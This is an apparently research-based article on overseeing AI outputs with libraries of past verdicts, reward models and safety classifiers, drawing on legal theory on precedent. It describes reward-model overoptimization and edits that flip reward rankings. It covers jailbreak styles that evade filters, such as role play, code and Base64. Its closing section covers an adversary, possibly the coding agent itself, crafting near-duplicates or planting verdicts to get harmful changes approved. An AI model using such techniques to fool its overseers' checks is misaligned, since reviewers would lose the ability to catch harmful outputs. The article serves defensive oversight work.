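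A(*X*) ⊆ A(*Y*) and R(*Y*) ⊆ R(*X*).

The first condition means every point in favour of the old change also applies to the new one. The second means every point against the new change also applied to the old one. For rejections, the two sets of factors swap roles.

Suppose a reviewer approved a pull request on Monday, and an agent opens another on Thursday and a third on Friday.

| | Monday (approved) | Thursday | Friday |
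|---|---|---|---|
| For approval | Tests pass; easy to undo | Tests pass; easy to undo; a second engineer has tried it | Tests pass; easy to undo; a second engineer has tried it |
| Against approval | Changes payment code; has no written description | Changes payment code | Changes payment code; adds an outside library |

Thursday's change has everything in its favour that Monday's had, and a second engineer has also tried it. It also has one fewer point against it, because someone has described it. Monday's approval therefore requires approving Thursday's change, even though the code may look quite different. This is a major advantage over matching by similarity, which doesn't show whether a difference makes the new case better or worse.

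This standard is hard to meet, however. Suppose there are ten factors, each present in half of all cases independently of the others. For each factor, one of the four combinations of present and absent across the past case and the new one breaks the match, so the probability that an approval covers a new case is (3/4)¹⁰, or about 6%. With 20 factors, it falls to 0.3%. An operator would need a large library to decide many cases this way.

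Approvals of the weakest changes cover the most new cases. If a reviewer approves a change to payment code whose only merit is passing tests, the approval also covers any other change that passes its tests and has no further points against it. Judges also reverse such borderline verdicts most often, so an operator should get a second opinion before letting one bind later cases.

Factors are either present or absent, but many relevant facts come in degrees. Legal theorists call these facts dimensions, and *Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* discusses them too. If the amount were treated as a dimension, the approval of a $4,800 payment would also apply to an otherwise identical payment of $3,000, without anyone having to set a limit.

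### How a judge can distinguish a case

Friday's change adds an outside library, which counts against it and was not part of Monday's case. Monday's approval therefore doesn't oblige the judge to approve this one. Rejecting it because of the library is what lawyers call distinguishing the precedent. The judge may also still approve it.

Mullins gives the example of a court that let an airline refuse a passenger's pet crocodile because it was a safety or hygiene risk, even though it was on a leash or in a cage. A later passenger wants to bring a dog that poses the same kind of risk and is also restrained. The court can't rule for this passenger merely because the dog is restrained, since it already decided in the first case that the risk outweighed the restraint. But it can rule for the passenger because the dog is an assistance animal, a factor absent from the first case.

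In Horty's other model, the "reason model", the first court's stated reason also constrains later courts. Suppose Monday's reviewer wrote, "Approved because it is easy to undo." That ranks being easy to undo above the two points against the change. An agent then submits another easily undone change to payment code, this time without passing tests. Under the result model, Monday's approval does not cover this change, because it lacks one of the points in favour. Under the reason model, the approval does cover it, because the stated reason still applies and there is no new point against the change.

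A short reason can therefore turn a sensible approval into a dangerously broad one. One remedy is to list "has no passing tests" as a factor against approval, so that the judge can use it to distinguish the case. *Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* examines this relation between lacking a favourable factor and having an unfavourable one. Another remedy is to ask reviewers to include everything they relied on in the reason, so that fewer later cases satisfy it.

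A later reviewer might also argue that the passing tests must have mattered on Monday, even though the first reviewer didn't mention them. Mullins calls this restrictive reinterpretation and shows that if judges may do it without limit, the reason model becomes equivalent to the result model. He would treat it as a limited way of overruling the precedent that should need its own justification. In a verdict library, the reviewer could record the reinterpretation as a correction to Monday's reason, so later judges see the narrower version.

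In both models, someone has to list the factors, and a judge can't use an unlisted difference to distinguish a case. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to find these factors for questions that people ask AI systems. They collected 33 questions about legal problems and held six workshops where 20 legal experts discussed what would make different kinds of answer appropriate. For a company that sells data about the players of its mobile games, the experts asked where it operated, whether any players were children, and whether its advertisers also collected data.

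GPT-4 then wrote variations of the questions that changed one such detail at a time. In one variation the advertisers collected no data, in another they collected it separately, and in a third they shared it with the company. Members of the public would rate five types of response to each variation, and the library would store the question with these ratings for an AI system to consult. This is a proposal for building a library, so there is no measured improvement over written rules. The variations would still be useful for oversight because they show which small changes reverse a verdict.

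### Precedents that conflict

A library can contain contradictory verdicts. Suppose that on Tuesday another reviewer rejected a change to payment code that passed its tests, was easy to undo, had been tried out by a second engineer, and was only five lines long. By the *a fortiori* standard, Monday's approval meant that this change had to be approved too, so the library would be inconsistent.

Both precedents then apply to Thursday's change. The case for approving it is at least as strong as it was for Monday's, and the case for rejecting it is at least as strong as it was for Tuesday's, because Thursday's change has the same point against it and lacks the advantage of being short. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* gives a similar example in which two conflicting cases require a court to decide a third for both the plaintiff and the defendant.

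Software can search for such pairs before they cause trouble. Each pair means that a reviewer made a mistake, standards changed, or the list of factors is incomplete. If Tuesday's reviewer rejected the change because it stored card numbers, adding that factor to the list removes the contradiction.

Legal systems also give some decisions more authority than others. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) adds the court and time of each decision to the formal model. When two verdicts conflict, a verdict library could likewise give priority to the later one or to the more senior reviewer's. But the later reviewer may have been careless, and the senior one may have applied rules that have since changed. If an approval would be hard to undo, the conflict is a good reason to order a fresh review.

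### What judges do with the cases they see

Case Law Grounding stores past comments or posts with their verdicts, and uses embeddings to retrieve the 15 nearest to a new one. The judge, who may be a person or a language model, marks which of the 15 are relevant precedents. The most common verdict among those precedents decides the new case, and the nearest precedent breaks a tie.

Chen and Zhang compared this method with giving the judge written guidelines, using 95 participants and the language model GPT-4 Turbo. The comparison covered three Reddit forums and two groups of people who had rated toxic posts. In four of these five groups, precedents raised agreement with the group's actual decisions by 16.0–23.3 percentage points for human judges and by 20.8–32.9 points for the model. In the fifth, a forum about personal disputes, neither improvement was statistically significant.

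Some of the human results come from very few cases. Participants judged comments in batches of ten, and only two batches came from the video-game forum and one from the coronavirus forum. The researchers also chose at random which cases counted as old and which as new, so the test does not show how well older verdicts predict later ones.

After marking the precedents, the participants gave their own verdicts. In the four groups where the vote helped, these verdicts were not significantly better than those of people who had only the guidelines. In the personal-disputes forum, they were 20 points better. So in most groups, the improvement came from making the judge follow the past cases, not just read them.

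In these tests, letting the judge exclude irrelevant precedents worked better in most groups than letting the judge overrule them. This is some evidence against the argument that a judge adds safety by noticing differences. But the goal was to reproduce a community's habits, which individual members may not share. A reviewer who rejects a precedent because the new code deletes recent backups has a much better reason than personal taste.

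The method also returns a verdict when the judge finds that none of the 15 cases applies. It treats them all as tied and follows the nearest one. In oversight, an output for which the judge finds no precedent should get a fresh review.

### When precedents mislead

Language models can follow bad precedents very closely. In *Class-RAG*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) describe a classifier they built at Meta to catch unsafe requests to AI systems. Its library stores each past request with a "safe" or "unsafe" label, an embedding and a short explanation. For a new request, it retrieves the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones. A small Llama 3 model trained for the task uses these to decide whether the request is safe.

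To see how much the model relied on the examples, the researchers reversed every label in the library and removed the explanations. The model changed its verdict from safe to unsafe on 99.49% of the safe requests, but from unsafe to safe on only 12.29% of the unsafe ones. The researchers attribute the difference to Llama's earlier safety training.

For oversight, it is better that false precedents mislead the model into rejecting safe requests than into approving unsafe ones, since a wrong rejection usually does less harm. Still, false precedents led the model to approve about one in eight unsafe requests. The model's resistance to precedents for approval would also be a problem if an operator legitimately relaxed a rule and added examples of newly permitted requests, because the model might keep rejecting them.

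Correctly labelled precedents can also mislead if they have little to do with the new case. The researchers tested Class-RAG on an unfamiliar set of requests, in their original form and with disguises such as deliberate typing errors. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which reaches 1 when a classifier separates safe from unsafe requests perfectly. The average score was 0.235 with four examples from the original library and 0.303 with none. On a second set, it was 0.914 with examples and 0.932 without. The differences suggest that irrelevant examples were worse than none, although the scores come from separate experiments.

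The researchers added 1,691 relevant examples to the library, taken from a separate part of the same two data sets. This raised the average score on the first set from 0.235 to 0.677 and the score on undisguised requests from 0.229 to 0.791. Adding only 212 examples raised the average to 0.501. None of this required retraining the model, so an operator could respond to a new kind of harm within hours instead of days or weeks.

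This improvement is measured against a model that had never seen the new kind of request. The researchers did not retrain a model on the same added examples, so the results don't show whether retrieval or retraining would be more accurate. On familiar, undisguised requests, Class-RAG and a version of Llama trained without retrieval both scored 1.000.

### Precedents as a way to find the right rule

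Precedents may help partly because they point the judge to the relevant rule. *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions* (Yang, Tran and colleagues, 2025) tested the use of precedents on images that might break any of 11 rules, on subjects from violence to spam. The library of precedents stores each image with a caption, a verdict, the rule in question and a rationale for the verdict. The system retrieves a stored image that resembles the new one and gives its rule and rationale to a model, which then judges the new image.

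A model writes the captions and rationales. If its verdict on a stored image disagrees with the human label, it criticises its caption, rewrites it and tries again. A case enters the library only if the model's verdict matches the human label. This keeps the rationales consistent with the verdicts, but it leaves out the images that the model still gets wrong, where it most needs a precedent.

Precedents improved the F1 score with only 16 labelled images per rule. F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1. The table compares the results with those from a prompt that contained the rules but no precedents.

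| Model | 11 rules: rules alone | 11 rules: with precedents | One rule: rules alone | One rule: with precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.584 | 0.726 | 0.712 | 0.771 |
| LLaVA | 0.552 | 0.613 | 0.639 | 0.654 |

For GPT-4o, the gain from precedents was 0.142 when it had to consider all 11 rules, but 0.059 when it had to check one known rule. More than half of the benefit therefore seems to come from identifying the relevant rule. An operator whose reviewers already know which rule to check would probably see a smaller improvement.

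The system also adapted well to a new rule. The researchers trained models on ten of the rules and gave them 16 images for the eleventh. Their method, which combined training on precedents with retrieval, scored 0.659 on the new rule, while LlavaGuard, a model trained on fixed rules, scored 0.492. It found 65% of the violations, compared with LlavaGuard's 36%, but a larger share of the images it flagged did not break the rule.

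Careful choice of precedents clearly improved the results. Compared with using no precedent, always using the nearest caption match raised the F1 score by 0.112, and using it only when the similarity was above 0.8 raised it by 0.170. Matching the images themselves at the same threshold raised it by 0.214. Captions, like embeddings, can leave out the detail that decides a case.

Software can also retrieve written rules instead of past verdicts. Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025), in *Classification is a RAG problem*, describe a hate-speech classifier built by their company, Contextual AI. For each new post, it retrieves the relevant passages of a detailed rulebook, and a language model decides whether the post breaks them.

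On 3,728 test posts, the system had an F1 score of 0.988, slightly below the 0.996 that OpenAI's moderation service scored when limited to its hate categories. The researchers then added three groups to the rulebook's list of protected people: Trump voters, homeless people and furries, a subculture whose members identify with animal characters. Without retraining, the system scored 0.972 on posts about these groups, while OpenAI's hate categories scored 0.923. That comparison favours the company's system, because the researchers could not give OpenAI's service the new rule.

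Editing the rulebook had side effects. When the researchers removed furries from the list, the system correctly allowed almost all attacks on them, but it also caught fewer attacks on Trump voters (86% instead of 94%), whose protection had not changed. Operators should therefore retest cases under the other rules after any amendment.

A rulebook is quicker to amend than a set of precedents. When a rule changes, somebody has to find and correct the past verdicts it affects, as CaseLaw's moderators do.

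### Precedent or automatic lookup

Precedents are useful in the many cases where a similar case exists but reusing its judgment automatically would be unsafe. For the two clean-up scripts, a reviewer who sees the approved version next to the new one can spot that `+30` has become `-30`. A reviewer can also use a precedent to settle part of the question, such as whether a new library is acceptable, and then check the rest of the change.

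But the operator still pays for every review. Chen and Zhang paid participants $15 to judge ten cases in 30–45 minutes, whether they worked from precedents or guidelines. That comes to $1.50 and 3–4.5 minutes per case. Reading 15 old comments also adds work, and for a difficult code change it could take longer than judging the change from scratch.

The larger saving comes from giving a cheaper judge some of the work of an expensive one. Suppose a human review costs $2, and a review by an AI judge with access to past human verdicts costs 5 cents. If the AI judge passes the 30% of cases it finds doubtful to a person, the average cost is 65 cents per case. An exact cache that found a match for 0.9% of cases, as in the replay of pull requests, would only reduce the average from $2 to $1.98. The operator would have to measure the AI judge's errors in the other 70% of cases to decide whether it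 is worth using.

Showing the judge only the nearest approval encourages the judge to look for similarities. Retrieving examples with both verdicts, as Class-RAG does, seems better, provided that each is close enough to be relevant. For important approvals, the operator could also ask the judge to list how the new output differs from the precedent, or to give a first verdict before seeing the precedent. If the judge then changes that first verdict, the operator can tell from the record that the precedent caused the change.

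### Cases against written principles

Legal scholars have long argued over whether judges should reason mainly from past cases or from general principles. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, applies this debate to AI. He compares using written principles to Ronald Dworkin's view that judges should interpret the law in light of the principles that best justify it. He compares case-based methods to the view of Cass Sunstein, who stressed reasoning by analogy and pointed out that people can agree on a decision without agreeing on the theory behind it.

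Sunstein's point is a strong practical argument for precedents. Two reviewers may both reject a script that deletes recent backups, one because it breaks a rule on data retention and the other because the deletion can't be undone. They can store the verdict without settling which reason matters more. Written rules also leave gaps. Chen and Zhang note that online communities often have standards that their guidelines don't mention, and that people interpret the same guideline differently.

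Past cases alone may not settle a new one, because several principles can fit the same verdicts. Suppose a library contains an approved change to payment code that was easy to undo and a rejected change to login code that was not. An agent now submits a change to login code that is easy to undo. The judge should approve it if the principle is that reversible changes are acceptable, but reject it if the principle is that login code needs special protection. Both principles explain the two precedents, so the judge needs some other basis for choosing between them. Caputo makes the same point about courts, which turn to considerations such as justice or policy when the precedents support more than one answer.

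This freedom also lets someone who wants a particular verdict look for precedents that support it. Feng and colleagues recount that modern scholars rejected casuistry, an older tradition of moral reasoning from cases, partly because people could use it manipulatively. Having software choose the precedents makes such manipulation harder, as long as the person seeking approval can't influence the choice.

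Caputo, like Chen and Zhang, sees a role for rules and cases together, but the measured evidence for combining them is limited. Chen and Zhang tested the two separately. In Yang and colleagues' image experiments, leaving out either the written rule or the rationale lowered the F1 score by about 0.02, which suggests that each adds a little to the other.

Cases can also improve the rules. Chen and Zhang describe online communities that use disputes over individual cases to write new guidelines. Reviewers of AI-written code could do the same. If they keep finding that Monday's approval doesn't apply because later changes add an outside library, the team should write a rule about outside libraries, so that the next reviewer doesn't have to discover the difference alone.

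## Reward models and classifiers trained on past judgments

Unlike a library of past cases, a model trained on verdicts (a learned evaluator) has no equivalent of a miss.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models learn from comparisons in which a person chose the better of two answers. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score *r* and assumes that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

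P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%.

Suppose people prefer A to B in 73 of 100 comparisons, and B to C in 73 of another 100. The best-fitting scores put A about one point above B, and B about one point above C. A is then two points above C, so the formula predicts that 88% of people would prefer A to C, although nobody has compared them.

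To score new answers, developers take a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, the score. For each recorded comparison, they calculate a loss of −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the chosen answer scored one point higher than the other, the loss is 0.31. If it scored one point lower, the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss. The network learns to detect features of the text that people tend to prefer, and it can then detect them in answers that nobody has judged.

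Lambert points out that only the differences between a reward model's scores matter. Adding five points to every score leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the scores have no natural pass mark. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) treated one reward model's scores as probabilities that an answer was correct. The model had learned from 26 million comparisons, but it predicted 90% where the true rate was 47%. An operator who uses a reward model to approve or reject outputs therefore has to set the pass mark using separate outputs that people have labelled as acceptable or not.

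### A score for every input

A safety classifier learns from such labels directly, but it too classifies inputs unlike any it was trained on. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested LlamaGuard-8B, a filter for chatbot requests, on three kinds of jailbreak, which are requests worded to get a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. The filter caught 50% of the attacks that used role play, 20% of those hidden in program code, and only 12% of those written in Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. It passed the rest as safe. A similarity cache would probably have found no match for the Base64 strings and sent them to a person.

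Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, give a limit on how much worse a reward model can do on new material:

error on new material ≤ error on old material + (*K*/2) × distance.

The distance measures how much the two collections of text differ, and *K* measures how sharply the score can change with the text. If the error on old material is 10%, the distance is 0.2 and *K* is 1, the error on new material is at most 20%. In practice the limit may be too loose to be useful, because a small edit can greatly change a large network's score, which makes *K* large. The limit also assumes that the same preferences hold for both collections.

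Wu and Choudhury tried to reduce the distance between old and new texts without collecting new labels. They trained one part of their model to tell the old texts from the new ones, and the rest to represent the texts so that the first part could not. At the same time, the model learned people's preferences from the old texts. The table compares this method with a reward model that used only the old labels and one that had labels for the new texts. The first two rows show accuracy, and the third shows the correlation with human ratings.

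| Old material → new material | Old labels only | Old labels and unlabelled new texts | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal advice in English → in Korean | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Legal advice in formal English → with slang and errors | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Short arguments → long student essays | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

The old judgments were still nearly as useful as new ones when only the language or spelling changed. When the task changed from rating a short argument to rating a whole essay, most of the loss remained even after matching the representations, and two simpler methods did just as well. By analogy, verdicts on small code changes may be a poor basis for judging large ones, even if the software matches their representations well.

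### How optimization leaves the judged outputs behind

Developers often use a reward model to improve the model whose outputs it scores. The simplest way is best-of-*n* sampling, where the model writes *n* answers and the software keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the developer repeatedly adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. With both methods, the answers become less like the ones people compared. Both also favour answers that the reward model overrates. If a thousand answers were equally good and their scores differed only by random error, the top-scoring answer would be the one with the largest error in its favour.

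In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how optimizing answers against a reward model affects their quality. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so a large reward model replaced the human judges. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimized answers against the small models and used the large one to check whether the answers had improved. At first both scores rose, but with further optimization the small model's score kept rising while the large model's fell.

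They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of

ln(new model's probability of an answer) − ln(old model's probability of it)

over the new model's answers. It is zero if the two models behave identically. For best-of-*n* sampling it is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so choosing the best of 16 answers gives 1.84. With *d* as the square root of the divergence, the true score under best-of-*n* sampling followed

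*R* = *d*(α − β*d*),

where α and β depend on the reward model. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the true score would peak at 1.25 when *d* was 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. It would be back to zero when *d* reached 5. For reinforcement learning, β ln *d* replaces β*d*. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

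Random error explains only part of this. If the errors are normally distributed and independent of quality, any gain in the measured score splits between real quality and error in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, half of the gain is real. But under these assumptions the true score could never fall, so something else must cause the fall. The most likely cause is that reward models make larger errors on the unusual answers that optimization finds.

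More labels raised the true score and reduced the later damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times did not help.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how the number of labels limits the benefit. Leaving out constants, the largest achievable improvement grows as

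√(min(*K*, ln *M*)),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is now the KL divergence that the developer allows. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln *M*, so it raises the achievable improvement by a factor of √2, or about 41%. Allowing more divergence than ln *M* adds nothing except risk.

The formula explained 97–99% of the variation in the experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons and again used a large reward model in place of people. The theory behind the formula is less realistic. It treats the quality of each answer as independent, so a verdict on one answer gives no information about similar ones. It also assumes that someone chose the pairs without knowing which answers were good, so it does not cover new verdicts on the answers that optimization finds.

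An operator can watch for over-optimization by dividing the stored comparisons in half, training a reward model on each, and using one model to guide training and the other to check the results. Lambert describes an experiment in which gains in the first model's score stopped carrying over to the second's after about 150,000 training samples. The check can miss faults that the two models share, and they are likely to share faults on outputs unlike anything in either half, so people should also read some of the highest-scoring outputs. Lambert's examples of such faults include long, confident answers that are no more helpful, and rare words repeated because they happen to raise the score.

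### Reweighting old judgments

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace part of the problem to how developers fit a reward model. No reward model reproduces people's preferences perfectly, so developers end up with the version that has the lowest average loss on the training data, which consists of the original model's answers. Once reinforcement learning has changed the model's answers, a different version of the reward model would fit them better.

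More comparisons of the old answers would not help, just as more points from one part of a curve can't make a straight line fitted to that part follow the rest of the curve. Statisticians call such an estimate inconsistent, meaning it does not approach the right value even with unlimited data.

Importance weighting corrects for this by giving more influence to old comparisons that the current model would be likely to produce. The weight of a comparison is

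*w* = [new(winner) × new(loser)] / [old(winner) × old(loser)],

where new(winner) is the current model's probability of writing the winning answer, and so on. If the current model is three times as likely as the old one to write each answer, the weight is 9. If it is a third as likely to write each, the weight is 1/9. Averaging the weighted losses estimates what the average loss would be on the current model's answers. People's preferences cancel out of the formula, on the assumption that they would still make the same choices, so the weights do not correct for drifting standards.

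Unequal weights leave fewer useful labels. The effective number of labels is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

Suppose 100 of 1,000 old labels have a weight of 9 and the other 900 have a weight of 1/9. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 8,111, so the effective number of labels is 1,000²/8,111, or about 123. The 900 low-weight labels add only about 23 to that number. To have an effective 2,000 labels, roughly the minimum that Gao and colleagues found, the operator would need more than 16,000 old labels with the same mix of weights.

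Real weights can be far more extreme, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its words. If the new model is 5% more likely to choose each word of a 100-word answer, it is about 131 times as likely to write the whole answer. A comparison of two such answers would have a weight of about 17,000.

Ackermann and colleagues therefore flattened the weights by raising them to the power 0.001. This turns a weight of 9 into 1.002 and a weight of 1/9 into 0.998. A label would count double only if its original weight exceeded 10³⁰⁰. Flattening keeps nearly all the labels useful but removes most of the correction.

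The researchers trained models to summarise text, pausing after every 100,000 samples to refit the reward model to the original labels with new weights. The table shows how often another reward model, which had also supplied the labels, preferred the trained models' summaries to reference summaries.

| Model | No refitting | One refit | Two refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
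| Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |

These are large improvements for a method that needs no new labels, although the gains on a chatbot task were only about three to four percentage points. It's less clear that the weights caused them. Training normally penalizes the model for moving away from its original version, but after each refit the researchers changed the penalty to measure distance from the latest version instead. In a separate set of single runs, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method with two refits reached 71.7%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came without refitting the reward model. Making the weights up to 30 times less flat had no consistent effect. Refitting with all the weights equal would show how much the weighting contributes.

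To use this method, an operator has to record which model wrote each judged output and be able to calculate that model's probability of writing it. The method also can't supply missing verdicts. If nobody has judged a change to login code, no weighting of past judgments will show how people would judge one.

### Unstable preferences and calibrated judges

A reward model can also misjudge an answer very similar to one it judged correctly. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examined pairs of answers that four reward models had ranked correctly and looked for small edits that reversed the ranking.

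For one kind of edit, the researchers calculated which words affected the score most and had GPT-4o replace them with words of similar meaning, repeating this until the ranking flipped. In one example, a user describes feeling better when drunk. The better reply suggests deep breathing instead of alcohol, and the worse one expresses happiness that the user enjoys drinking. After both replies were reworded without changing their advice, the reward model scored the worse one higher. In another kind of edit, the researchers added a sentence to the worse reply calling it helpful and safe, and one to the better reply warning that it might be harmful.

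The rewordings are better evidence of instability than the added sentences, since an added warning is a new claim that might influence a person too. Neither test shows how often rankings flip by accident, because the researchers used the reward model's internal calculations to search for edits that worked and kept only those. But optimization also searches for whatever raises the score, so these weaknesses matter even if ordinary users rarely run into them.

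Agnihotri and Kapoor report more encouraging results. Their judge is a language model with 26 billion parameters that estimates the probability that a solution to a math problem has the correct final answer. They ran it twice on each solution, swapping the order of the options "correct" and "incorrect", and averaged the two probabilities. They then adjusted the probabilities using 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, and made no further changes while using the judge to guide the training of a small language model.

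The calibration error is calculated by sorting answers into ten groups by predicted probability, finding the gap in each group between the average prediction and the share of correct answers, and averaging the gaps in proportion to group size. Over the 25,600 answers that the small model wrote during training, the error was 0.074. It was 0.141 for a comparison judge built on the same language model, which took its probabilities from the model's ordinary next-word predictions.

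The judge's average probability stayed 4–6 percentage points below the true accuracy throughout, so the small model was not learning to inflate its score. The small model's accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as with training on the correct answers (76.9%). Training with the comparison judge raised it to 75.5%, but the difference between the two judges was too small to be conclusive.

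Calibration was worse on difficult problems. When the researchers trained the small model only on 1,758 problems that it usually got wrong, the judge gave answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were correct. If the judge accepted every answer it rated above 50%, it would accept 65% of the correct answers and 9–10% of the wrong ones. Because wrong answers were much more common, about 40% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

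The judge was also overconfident about code in a separate test. Of the programming answers it rated above 90% before adjustment, only 74% were correct. With the adjustment from mathematics, its calibration error on code was 0.142. An adjustment based on 100 labelled programming answers instead reduced the error to 0.090. It is therefore worth collecting a few fresh verdicts on each new type of output.

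These findings are compatible with the ones on unstable preferences. Calibration is an average over the answers a model happens to write, so a well-calibrated judge can still fail on an edit chosen to fool it. Nobody searched for edits that would fool the calibrated judge. The training was also a single run of 100 steps on mathematics, with a judge much larger than the model it trained. Longer training or a more capable model might produce answers that the judge overrates.

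### Turning one verdict into many

When people discover a new kind of failure, they may have only one judged example of it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether one example is enough to repair a jailbreak filter. They took one successful attack from each of six strategies and had a language model write about a thousand imitations of each, using the same trick to ask for different harmful things. They then retrained the filter on these imitations and on ordinary requests.

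Retraining the filter cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds more than 240-fold, and that of variants missing from its training examples more than 15-fold. One strategy, for example, hid harmful requests in simple codes. The training examples shifted the letters of the alphabet or replaced them with numbers, while the new variant used Morse code. Because the new variants partly resembled the training examples, the result doesn't show how well the filter would work against a wholly new strategy.

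When the researchers retrained the filter on repeated copies of the original attacks, the average success rate of attacks across familiar and unseen variants was 12%. With the imitations, it was about 1.3%. The filter blocked few additional harmless requests, partly because the researchers set its threshold to keep the refusal rate steady. They also had a language model write search patterns to catch the attacks, which worked well on familiar attacks but much less well on the variants.

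The method depends on someone noticing the first attack, and by then that attack has already succeeded. Peng and colleagues note that this may be acceptable if a single failure does little harm, but not if one answer could cause a disaster. An attacker who knows how the filter gets its training data might also design attacks so that a filter trained on them generalises badly.

In 2025, Anthropic listed rapid response among its safeguards for models that might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, alongside real-time classifiers, monitoring after the fact and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. Anthropic acknowledged in a separate report that year that the safeguards may become more or less effective as attackers and defenders adapt. In 2026, it said that the classifiers for its Claude Fable 5 model might also change in response to feedback and experience. These documents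 show that Anthropic uses rapid response, but they aren't evidence that it achieves the same reductions against real attackers.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a similar system at the security company Sangfor. People confirm each new failure and describe it with examples. One AI agent generates training data from this evidence, and another checks the data against the same evidence. This check is useful because a generated example may lose what made the original harmful, and training on it would then teach the filter to block harmless content.

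### Sending unfamiliar outputs to fresh review

An operator can add a separate test for unfamiliar inputs to a learned evaluator, as the equivalent of a cache miss. The system at Sangfor gives each conversation a novelty score. Its threshold is the score that only 1% of training conversations exceed when each is compared with the rest of the training data. The system keeps new conversations above this threshold as possible examples of a harmful subject the filter has never learned about.

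About 1% of familiar conversations should therefore exceed the threshold too, which can create a lot of work. If 100 of 100,000 outputs are unfamiliar and the test catches 90 of them, it would also flag about 999 familiar ones. Reviewing all 1,089 at $2 each would cost $2,178, or about $24 for each unfamiliar output found. This may be worthwhile for code approvals but not for a chatbot's small talk.

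A novelty score should work best when the new output looks different from past ones, as a Base64 string does. It is poor at catching small but decisive changes like the one in the clean-up script.

The evaluator's confidence is easier to use. An operator could accept verdicts with a calibrated probability above 95% or below 5% and send the rest to a person. This catches cases where the evaluator is uncertain, including some that resemble past cases. But the results on hard mathematics and code show that confidence is least reliable where the evaluator lacks knowledge, so it can't replace a test for novelty.

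If several reward models trained on the same judgments give an output very different scores, the old labels probably don't settle how to judge it. Lambert lists such groups of models, called ensembles, among the ways to reduce over-optimization. Ensembles take more compute to run than a single model, and their models can all make the same mistake because they learned from the same examples.

An evaluator's internal activity can reveal changes that don't show in its score. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. On pairs of answers about harmful subjects, a detector using these features recognised 92–95% of the ranking reversals caused by rewording. A detector using the raw internal activity was right only 51–56% of the time, close to chance. But each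 detector learned from examples of the kind of edit it had to find. Each also compared two answers, so it isn't directly suited to approving a single output.

While a model is still in training, the operator can also track how far it has moved from the version whose outputs people judged. A sharp fall in the effective number of labels would be a good reason to stop and collect new verdicts. KL divergence is a simpler but imperfect measure. Gao and colleagues point out that a model can change a lot in ways that don't affect quality, and that a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially.

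For approvals, it makes sense to require an output to pass both a novelty test and a confidence limit, because the two checks make mistakes on different outputs. Outputs that fail either check get fresh verdicts, which become new training data. Sangfor's system recalculates its novelty threshold with each new version of the filter, so that subjects it has learned no longer count as novel. However, a few dozen new examples might make a subject look familiar before the evaluator can judge it well. The operator should therefore keep some of the fresh verdicts out of the training data and resume automatic approval of that kind of output only when the evaluator agrees with those verdicts often enough.

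## Near-duplicates made to deceive the match

A novelty test catches a harmful output only if the output looks unfamiliar, so anyone who wants it approved has a reason to make it resemble something reviewers have already accepted. This adversary might be an outsider who can influence what a coding agent writes, or the agent itself if its training rewarded it for getting changes approved.

The attacks and defences tested below mostly involve caches of AI answers, where a successful attack gives someone a wrong or harmful answer. The results show how easily an adversary can fool similarity matching, but not how often fooling it could lead to a wrong oversight verdict.

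### What an adversary can gain

One aim is to get a bad output approved by having it matched to an output that was already approved. For example, an adversary could wait until a reviewer has approved a script that deletes old backups, then submit a version that deletes recent ones, hoping the two are similar enough to match.

An attacker could instead try to make a good output inherit a rejection. Someone who wants a security hole to stay open could submit several bad changes that resemble the likely fix. Reviewers would rightly reject them, and the cache might then reject the fix as well.

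In that example, the adversary plants stored judgments for a later case to match. An attacker can similarly plant an answer in a cache by sending a request that leads the model to give a harmful answer but is close to a question other people are likely to ask. The cache stores the answer and returns it when they ask, so the attacker never needs access to the stored data. A planted verdict can be harder to find than a planted answer, because the verdict may be correct. If a reviewer approves a harmless change, rechecking that approval will reveal nothing wrong, even if the adversary obtained it only so that a harmful change could match it.

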